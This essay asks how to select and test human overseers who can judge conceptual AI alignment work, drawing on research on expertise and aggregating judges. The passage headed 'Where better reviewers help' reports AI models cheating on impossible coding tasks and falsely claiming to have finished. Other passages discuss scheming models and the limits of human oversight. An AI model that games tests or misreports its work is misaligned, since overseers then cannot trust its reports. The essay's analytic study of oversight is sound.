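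John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replies that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. This is certainly true of philosophers. Ten philosophers who accept a view may have ten separate good reasons for it, or they may all have picked it up in the same seminar.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have learned the methods and beliefs those experts consider fundamental. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. Two eminent philosophers might recommend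 different candidates because they are looking for different abilities. Philosophers also have a stake in believing that their training is valuable.

Conflicts of interest are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A manager can find out whether a reviewer owns shares in the company whose model they are reviewing. But a person with no stake in the answer may still be a poor judge, and Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole discipline. Consulting other members of the discipline won't expose a bias that they share.

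He thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, and he uses eclipse predictions to show how a novice can check them. Most people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

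Few philosophical claims can be checked the way an eclipse prediction can. No observation will show whether utilitarianism is true, so the chain of teachers and recommendations doesn't start with a verified expert. Some questions in alignment research can be checked, such as whether a method that worked on a weak model will also work on a stronger one. A good record on those would be worth having, though it would be weaker evidence of good judgment on questions that never resolve.

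Goldman also describes a weaker sort of expert, who knows the evidence and arguments about a question but may not have the right answer. In philosophy, novices can partly check for this knowledge. They could ask a candidate to explain the case for taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and then ask several one-boxers whether the explanation is fair. A candidate who fails doesn't know the debate, but one who passes may still be bad at telling which arguments work.

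### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They set out to explore their differences and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

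Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The infections produced early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and learned what happened to them. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

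Kahneman and Klein discuss lists of professions with and without real expertise. Philosophy is on neither list, so we have to apply the conditions to each philosophical ability separately. Rating arguments partly meets them. An argument that relies on a word changing its meaning halfway through is invalid whatever its subject, so there is a regularity to learn. When someone in a seminar points out the ambiguity, the speaker can often see the mistake at once. Case judgments may have regularities too, but philosophers get no independent feedback on their verdicts. Feedback on bottom-line answers is even scarcer.

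Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A philosophy teacher who expects students to find a standard verdict convincing, and grades them partly on how well they explain it, may also be causing the agreement that confirms this expectation. Such a teacher would see the Warsaw students' move towards the textbook verdicts as success, whether or not the verdicts were correct.

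These conditions apply to intuition, which philosophers rely on less when they work through an argument line by line. But their reasoning has to start from premises, and they often judge by intuition whether a premise is plausible or an objection is serious.

Kahneman's experience suggests that interviews may be a poor way to find good judges. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt confident that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

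### Consistency without correct answers

Experts also lose accuracy by being inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, evidently because a model applies the same weights every time.

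Consistency can be measured without an answer key. David Weiss and James Shanteau's Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index assumes that a good judge gives different ratings to different items and similar ratings to the same item on different occasions. Suppose two judges rate four arguments from 0 to 10, then rate them again a month later.

| Argument | Judge A's ratings | Judge B's ratings |
|---|---|---|
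| 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 5 |
| 2 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 6, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |

Let mᵢ be a judge's average rating of argument i, m the judge's average over all n arguments, and dᵢ the difference between the two ratings of argument i. Then

discrimination = 2 × Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = Σdᵢ² / 2n

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Judge A's averages for the four arguments are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5, which average 5. The squared distances from 5 add up to 29, so discrimination is 2 × 29/3, or 19.3. Each pair of ratings differs by 1, so inconsistency is 4/8, or 0.5. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives an index of about 39.

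Judge B's averages are 7, 6, 4 and 3, which put the arguments in the same order. But discrimination is only 6.7, and inconsistency is 8 because each pair of ratings differs by 4. The index is therefore about 0.8. Someone who chose ratings at random would have an index of about 1 on a long test, so there is no sign that Judge B can tell these arguments apart. Four arguments are too few for a real test, since about one random rater in twenty would have an index above 6.6.

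Researchers have compared the index with accuracy on tasks with correct answers. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.46. Among 12 experienced golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, although the researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball rolled. The samples are small, but the results suggest that consistent discrimination often accompanies skill.

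CWS scores don't always distinguish experts from novices. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related flying scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flying experience.

The index also doesn't measure whether the ratings are right. If Judge C gives each argument 10 minus Judge A's rating, Judge C ranks the best argument last and the worst first, but has the same index as Judge A. Someone who rated arguments purely by length would have zero inconsistency and therefore an infinite index.

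Repeating a test is awkward with philosophical arguments because people remember them. A judge who recalls giving an argument 8 may give it 8 again to be consistent. Researchers could disguise the repeats by changing the wording or order, as in the experiments that revealed order effects in philosophers. They would also have to allow for learning. When Cooper re-checked her ratings for the argument dataset LMCA, they moved closer to the eventual group average. If these changes were improvements, the index would have penalised her for making them.

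### Similarity to other judges

Another approach is to compare judges with one another. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that on yes-or-no questions, people who agree more with others tend to be more accurate. If one judge is right with probability p, another is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they will give the same answer with probability

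pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose one judge is right 70 per cent of the time. A second judge who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with the first on 62 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), while one who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on 54 per cent. Comparing these agreement rates doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

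If the second judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the figures become 44 and 48 per cent, and the worse judge looks better. Kurvers and colleagues therefore compare each person with everyone else in the group and require the group to be right more than half the time on average.

The method worked well on real data. Among 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions, each doctor's average agreement with the others correlated with accuracy at 0.83. The correlation was 0.84 for 90 geopolitical forecasters and 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms. The best performers tended to give the same correct answers, while poor performers made many different mistakes. But agreement with the others did not indicate accuracy on questions that most people got wrong.

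The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene had published a more elaborate method in 1979, which estimates the correct answers and the judges' accuracy together. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.
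4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose the method estimates that one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and five others are each right 60 per cent of the time. If the first judge says yes and the other five say no, the first judge's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9 (0.9/0.1). The other five votes together multiply the odds of no by about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power), so the answer is narrowly yes.

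However, the votes would fit equally well if every estimated answer were wrong and the judge who seemed to be right 90 per cent of the time were right only 10 per cent of the time. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that most judges do better than chance. They can test that assumption for medical diagnoses later, against the patients' actual health, but in philosophy, whether most judges do better than chance is much of what we wanted to find out.

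Both methods can fail when some members of a group share their errors, even if the group is right more than half the time. Imagine nine philosophers, six of whom belong to one school and always give the same answers, which are right 55 per cent of the time. The other three think independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time. Members of the school agree with the other eight judges 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the three better judges. Dawid and Skene's method would also favour the school, because the school always has a majority. It would treat the school's answers as correct and estimate its members' accuracy at 100 per cent.

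The choice of group also affects who looks like an expert. On whether God exists, comparing philosophers of religion with one another would favour the theists, who are the majority in that field, while comparing them with the rest of the profession would favour the atheists.

### Nine judges and one mistake

Correlated error also determines how much a panel improves on a single judge. Suppose nine judges are each right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least five of them are right is

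Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from nine. The sum is about 0.73, so the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. With 99 independent judges, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

If the nine judges share every error, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, and adding ninety more judges with the same errors does not change that figure. They would also be unanimous on every question, which would look to an outsider like better evidence than the independent panel's split votes.

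Real experts fall in between. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports an average correlation of 0.60 between judges, and cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this correlation is presumably due to experts responding to the same facts. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.60, averaging nine equally accurate judges would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6)). A company might then gain more from adding one judge with a different background than from adding several with similar backgrounds.

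### Answers that are more popular than expected

Giving more weight to confident people may not help when the majority is wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who did not communicate and took the answer of whichever person was more confident. This worked well when most people were right, but when most were wrong, it produced worse decisions than the better member of the pair made alone. People's confidence reflected how widely others shared their answer more than whether it was correct.

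*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) instead asks people to predict how others will answer, and chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes.

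Suppose 60 per cent of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, but 90 per cent would if it really were. People who know both percentages, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a "yes" vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual "yes" vote is lower than they predict, so "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals, but only 14 per cent for general-knowledge questions. Prelec and colleagues point out that the method can be applied to claims nobody can verify, which makes it attractive for philosophy.

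The first PhilPapers survey accidentally collected much of the necessary data. On most questions, including scientific realism, philosophers underestimated support for the leading view. Those views are therefore surprisingly popular, so the method would usually pick the majority view.

Treating these results as discoveries would be a mistake. The method works for the Philadelphia question because some people know that Harrisburg is the capital, and they know it because it is true. If philosophical arguments tend to lead people to the truth, then fewer philosophers would have accepted scientific realism had it been false, but whether arguments do this is the point in dispute. The gap between the votes and the predictions might also have a more ordinary explanation, such as a few famous critics making a minority view seem more common than it was.

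The method looks more promising for finding a hidden flaw in an argument. Suppose that 60 out of 100 reviewers accept an argument and expect 90 per cent of reviewers to do the same. The other 40 see a subtle flaw, but expect 70 per cent to miss it. On average, the reviewers predict that 18 per cent will reject the argument. Since 40 per cent actually do, rejection is "surprisingly popular" and the method selects the minority's answer. But the numbers would be the same if those 40 reviewers had all fallen for the same fallacious objection. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents' knowledge and competence limit the method.

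### Ruling out poor judges

All these methods are better at excluding bad judges than at certifying good ones, because accuracy requires a fair degree of consistency, but a consistent judge can easily be inaccurate. The error bound for order effects also applies to one judge's repeated verdicts. A judge who reverses 40 per cent of them, with no new information, must have an average error rate of at least 20 per cent. A judge who never changes a verdict could have any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

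The same asymmetry applies to ratings. If a judge's errors on two occasions don't tend to cancel out, the validity of each set of ratings can't exceed the square root of the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 0.25 therefore means a validity of at most 0.5. A correlation of 0.81 raises the limit to 0.9, but the validity could still be zero.

Excluding poor judges can help a lot even if nobody knows who the best ones are. Suppose five members of a nine-person panel are right 70 per cent of the time and the other four are right half the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 76 per cent of the time. Removing the four weaker judges raises this to 84 per cent, but it doesn't correct errors that the remaining five share.

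Simple logic questions, such as the one about roses and petals, can also rule out candidates who accept an invalid argument, since an overseer needs to be able to spot one. Rejecting the argument shows only that a candidate can catch easy mistakes.

Disagreement with other judges is a weaker reason to exclude someone than inconsistency is, because the person who disagrees may be the only one who noticed a flaw. People can sometimes recognise an insight that they couldn't have had themselves. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, who saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed but could appreciate once someone led them through the position. So a consistent outlier should get the chance to explain the objection before anyone discards their ratings. The other judges would still need to look for a reply, because a fallacious objection may also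 look convincing when explained.

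## Why is conceptual alignment work hard for human overseers to check?

A reviewer who can't tell whether an argument is correct may still know something about where it came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist could check the claims in a string theory textbook, while someone who knows no physics could look up the authors' reputations and ask whether other physicists reviewed the book. Most real evaluation combines both approaches.

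Carlsmith's example is a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. Hearing the story multiplies the odds that the alibi is true by

P(story this good | alibi true) / P(story this good | alibi false)

If Bob would tell a story this good 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, hearing it multiplies the odds that it is true by 8. But if Bob is clever enough to tell one this good 80 per cent of the time either way, hearing it doesn't change the odds.

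A reviewer usually has good reason to think that a colleague who submits a safety argument tried to get it right, and has some idea of the mistakes that people in that position make. The reviewer knows much less about how an AI system arrived at its argument, and so has to rely more on reading the argument itself. That is often not enough even when a human wrote it. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, complaining that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another leading researcher, and still couldn't tell who was right. Yudkowsky is not a neutral source, but the dispute did last, and nobody thought that either man was trying to deceive anyone.

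### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith describes a range in how hard research is to evaluate. At the easy end, success is a number that goes up, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text, and checking it takes very little reading. Most science is harder to evaluate because someone has to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments and mathematical proofs keep correcting those judgments. Conceptual research is harder still because it lacks these corrections.

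In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) worked at the easy end of this range. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. To measure the experimental part, they gave AI models eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, and the model then planned the next experiment. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each became the standard.

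The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

The scores settled this, even though an expert reviewer might well have objected to some of the models' reasoning. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation, but it still did about as well as the best humans. Its multiplier was 1.68 on the seven problems it agreed to attempt, though the interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81.

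Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose results are easy to verify, and they left out picking the problem, which is the first part of their own definition. They also hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems. Both models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few problems the drops were not statistically significant. The researchers could measure these drops because they still had the scores, which nobody has in conceptual research.

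Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and he points to the same kind of persistent disagreement that the PhilPapers surveys found. But he grants that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions. He also grants that reviewers don't need to find the truth straight away, because getting AI systems to do research as good as the best humans' would already help a great deal.

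These concessions are fair, and the agreement Cooper and colleagues found among their six raters gives the first some support. But they reassure an AI company less than a philosophy journal, because a journal can publish two excellent papers that contradict each other, while the company has to act on one of them. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment work. Carlsmith observes that developers who misjudge an idea for making models more capable lose a training run and try again, while those who accept a flawed safety argument may not get a second attempt.

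### Tasks that people systematically misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues develop this worry into an argument about AI agents that do alignment research. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model is scheming.
2. Producing this assessment involves tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge.
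3. Some errors in these tasks will therefore get past human reviewers, including the reviewers whose approval trains the agents.
4. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, a company may release a dangerous model first.
5. The agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and training them on human approval is not enough to achieve that.

Bowkis and colleagues call the tasks in step 2 "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though it is difficult to define what makes something one. On the hard-to-supervise tasks, people's judgments of the finished work are unreliable and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

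One historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. The belief was sensible, since sound and water waves both need a medium, and the best physicists of the 1870s would probably have approved a paper that relied on it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. More careful reviewing probably wouldn't have exposed the error.

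Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. We can't tell from one famous mistake how often experts misjudge what a safety test means, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of written reasoning, such as the forecasting tournament in which raters consistently overrated long explanations. Averaging the opinions of eleven raters did not remove that bias, so it was systematic in the sense the argument depends on.

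The first of their two main examples is judging what a proxy measurement shows. Researchers run honesty tests, experiment on deliberately flawed models or examine a model's internal workings, and then somebody has to judge how much the results reveal about whether an advanced model is safe. Leaving only the routine work to agents doesn't keep this judgment entirely with humans, because an agent that runs the tests also decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A reviewer who reads the final report has accepted all those decisions unless she goes back and examines them.

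The second example is combining correlated evidence, as with the ten papers that all rest on one unproved assumption. Errors can be correlated because agents share training data, reviewers share biases or studies share methods. A reviewer will easily notice that two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can have a hidden connection even when no two of them are correlated.

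Suppose assumptions A and B are each true half the time, independently of each other. Study 1 is wrong if A is false, and study 2 is wrong if B is false. Study 3 is wrong if A and B are both true or both false. Each study is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, twice the one in eight that independence would imply. A reviewer who compared every pair of studies would find no correlation between their errors and would still underestimate the risk that all three are wrong.

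A reviewer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would have a simpler pattern of correlations, but would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

### Where better reviewers help

Recent AI systems have often made mistakes that were easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. They expect AI errors to become harder to spot than human errors as agents take on work that is harder to verify. How much a better reviewer would help depends on why the errors are hard to spot.

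One reason is that training on a reviewer's approval leaves behind the errors she misses. A better reviewer therefore helps more than one might expect. Suppose a system's papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones. If training removes the same share of each kind as she catches, the new papers will contain 2.5 obvious errors and 25 subtle ones, and she will miss about 12.6 of these when she reviews them. If she caught 80 per cent of the subtle errors, 12.5 errors would remain after training, and she would miss about 2.1.

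The better reviewer lets through a sixth as many errors because her skill reduces errors both during the training and in the final review. The gain would be smaller if the training also produced new kinds of error that neither reviewer could detect.

Some AI errors are hard to spot only because they are unfamiliar, and reviewers can learn to recognise these. Experience with AI-written research may help more here than a distinguished record of refereeing human papers. The volume of AI research is a different problem, because even excellent reviewers miss things when they have to hurry. The number of possible connections between papers also grows faster than the number of papers, from 45 pairs among ten papers to 499,500 among a thousand.

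Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes. A perceptive reviewer may notice an assumption that runs through all their work, but if people with her background gave the feedback that trained the agents, she may share the assumption and overlook it.

Finally, a solution to alignment may rely on arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such arguments might use concepts alien to people, or rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. Selecting better reviewers can't solve this problem, because even the best human reviewer would be unable to follow the argument. Chess players can test a computer's baffling move by playing out the game, but testing a baffling safety argument that way would mean releasing the model.

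Arguments that are hard to check only because of their length are less of a problem, since a team could check them in parts, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who may only need to settle the one step that decides the dispute. But for a safety assessment, someone would still have to put the parts back together. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and correlated findings.

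### Experiments on the checking itself

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can help solve this problem. He thinks experimental alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, so he expects companies to be able to automate it first. They could then use a vast amount of automated experimental work to improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, reach those results with the system's help. In philosophy, researchers could write subtly bad arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them.

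Experiments could also help people evaluate the process. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work on a system that manipulates the evidence about how it will behave.

Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, with tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else. They are more doubtful that the results would carry over to tasks nobody can grade. Their example is an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing, but it will look just as successful in training.

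The plan is promising for techniques that researchers can test on questions with known answers. It is weaker when they have to judge whether a technique that worked for string theory will also work for moral philosophy, because that judgment itself requires a conceptual argument. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy. He also expects that building AI researchers as good as the best humans will mostly take experimental work, but he grants that someone will still have to combine the evidence into a judgment that these AIs are safe.

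### Could AI philosophy fall behind without anyone noticing?

Wei Dai worries that AI systems will become very good at tasks that people can score while their philosophy lags behind. The title of one of Dai's posts, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares this with image generators, which for years produced convincing portraits of people with six fingers. The comparison may be too optimistic, because philosophical errors are harder to notice than an extra finger.

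Dai's main reason is that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Without a good account of what makes philosophical reasoning succeed, developers would struggle to train for it or to tell whether the training had worked. In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

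Dai has also suggested that alignment training could distort a system's philosophy. Nobody has settled what morality is, so a competent philosopher should not be entirely sure that serving human wishes is always right. Training that rewards firm loyalty to humans would tend to suppress this doubt. If so, a reviewer could mistake the change for better reasoning and approve of it. Dai is unsure how serious these problems are, but thinks the uncertainty is itself a reason for concern.

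In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy by default, because a system that is better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy. He thinks the main problem is whether the system will use this ability in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself.

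His main example is manipulation. A very capable system may be able to predict that a person will approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't just ask her which description would be manipulative, because it would also have to choose how to word that question. The system therefore needs to extend the human concept of manipulation well to situations that people have never faced.

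Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on such cases. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that a model shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. This is a good reason not to demand perfect philosophy from the first AI researchers. It answers Dai less well, because Dai worries about the order in which abilities arrive. Carlsmith also says it might matter a great deal whether philosophical ability comes early enough to help with alignment.

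In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger is optimistic partly because philosophy needs few physical experiments, so it could advance quickly. Humans also acquired philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so systems that people deliberately train to think clearly should do better. But this second argument assumes that humans do have such knowledge, and one of the post's examples is an answer to a probability puzzle that the blogger admits is disputed. Anyone who doubts that philosophers are reliable will find this argument less reassuring.

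Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning instead of their conclusions. This should produce systems slightly better than their graders, and those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. They seem able to do this up to a point, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to write philosophy as good as his.

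However, each generation's standards may also drift. If they correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and nothing corrects the drift, the tenth generation's standards will correlate at only about 0.35 with the human ones (0.9 to the tenth power). Some of this drift might be the improvement that the plan is meant to produce, but the humans who set the original standards couldn't tell whether it was. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers that several separately trained systems agree on. This would help only if the systems didn't inherit the same mistakes from similar data and graders.

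Another plan, which the post credits to Carl Shulman, is to build AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. Researchers would test them on questions they can check in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer about philosophy. Like hiring a good forecaster to judge philosophical arguments, this assumes that skill in one field carries over to another. Both plans could fail because, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, the right answer in ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, and success in physics would not test those.

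### The abilities an overseer needs

Conceptual alignment work requires the ability to rate arguments more often than any other ability. An overseer uses it when she decides whether a test on a weak model supports a conclusion about a strong one, or whether an objection defeats a premise. She also has to notice how arguments depend on one another, which separate scores for each argument won't show.

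When a result depends on a contested concept, a human overseer has to judge cases, such as whether a summary that omits a failed experiment is dishonest, or whether an AI system's persuasive advice is manipulation. A wrong judgment in the design of a test can affect every result the test produces.

Reaching the right position matters most at the end, when the company needs a probability that the model is safe. Events may eventually show whether that estimate was reasonable, which isn't true of most answers in philosophy. Carlsmith suggests that people can examine safety arguments for less risky releases and grade short-term forecasts. Ethics never provides such feedback, so an overseer's verdicts on manipulation can't be scored even partly, as her safety estimates can. She can make a good estimate without knowing which moral theory is true, but she needs to recognise when a safety argument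 depends on an unstated assumption that a particular theory is true.

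## Could a selection process for overseers work in practice?

Companies already pay people to judge AI systems' philosophical reasoning, and seem to choose them mainly by qualifications and interviews. *Philosophy PhD*, a job advertisement from Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI labs, asks for a doctorate in philosophy, finished or in progress, or a master's degree with exceptional depth in one area. Applicants upload a résumé, answer an AI interviewer's questions about it and submit a form, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The job pays $25 to $60 an hour for writing and checking difficult philosophy questions, each with one correct answer and nine subtly wrong ones. A doctorate is reasonable evidence that someone can do this work, but an overseer also has to judge arguments on questions that have no agreed answer.

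The job described in xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026) is closer to oversight. xAI wants people who can check arguments for validity, hidden premises and category errors, and who can put an opposing view in its strongest form before criticising it. It prefers a PhD but doesn't require one, and pays $35 to $75 an hour. These are sensible abilities to ask for, but it is hard to find out who has them. Kahneman's experience with officer candidates suggests that an interviewer's confidence is a poor guide.

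Samuel Elgin describes similar work in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). As a consultant to AI firms, he gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its argument, and reports to the firm on what went well and badly. This work is meant to train the models to reason more rigorously, so people like Elgin are already overseers in a small way.

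The best-documented recruitment is for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. It sought moral philosophers with a PhD or equivalent experience and recruited 53 people. Of these, 64 per cent had a doctorate, and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. About 83 per cent came from the United States, Britain or Canada, which is why Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in an article also called *MoReBench*, suggest studying moral reasoning across more cultures.

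These experts mostly wrote criteria instead of grading the models. For each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, one expert listed at least 20 features of good or bad reasoning, with weights from −3 to +3, and a second expert revised the list. An AI judge then checked the models' reasoning against the list. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research, although a climber has early signs of altitude sickness. Explaining that turning back could lead to deaths by delaying a treatment has a weight of +3, and recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a colleague has a weight of −3.

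Two experts who independently checked responses against these criteria agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.75. The forecasters who rated one another's explanations reached only 0.24. It is much easier to agree on whether a response mentions the lost research than on whether the response is good. But someone still has to decide which considerations matter and how much, and the kappa doesn't measure whether two experts working separately would write the same list. The second expert also had instructions to remove criteria that assume claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. This limits the influence of one expert's opinions but builds the profession's opinions into the criteria.

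*MoReBench* also tested whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same on average (0.53 and 0.55). This is some evidence that people can specify good moral reasoning without deciding which answer is right. The criteria also separated good arguments from poor ones, but this was an easier test, because the writers had been told to produce the poor ones by reasoning like an average middle schooler and ignoring important considerations. An overseer is more likely to meet an argument that resembles the good ones but has a single hidden mistake.

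### Philosophers inside the labs

AI labs also employ philosophers. By July 2026, Daily Nous listed Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman about to join them. It also listed five philosophers at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin at DeepMind. In the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company has "just hired a whole bunch of them".

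Public sources mostly give names and roles, with much less about how the companies compared candidates. According to the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, labs sometimes offer philosophy students jobs before they graduate. A lab that does so has little research to judge them by. Technical requirements may also narrow the field. One commenter on Daily Nous, who was finishing a PhD in AI ethics, found that most jobs at AI firms required programming expertise.

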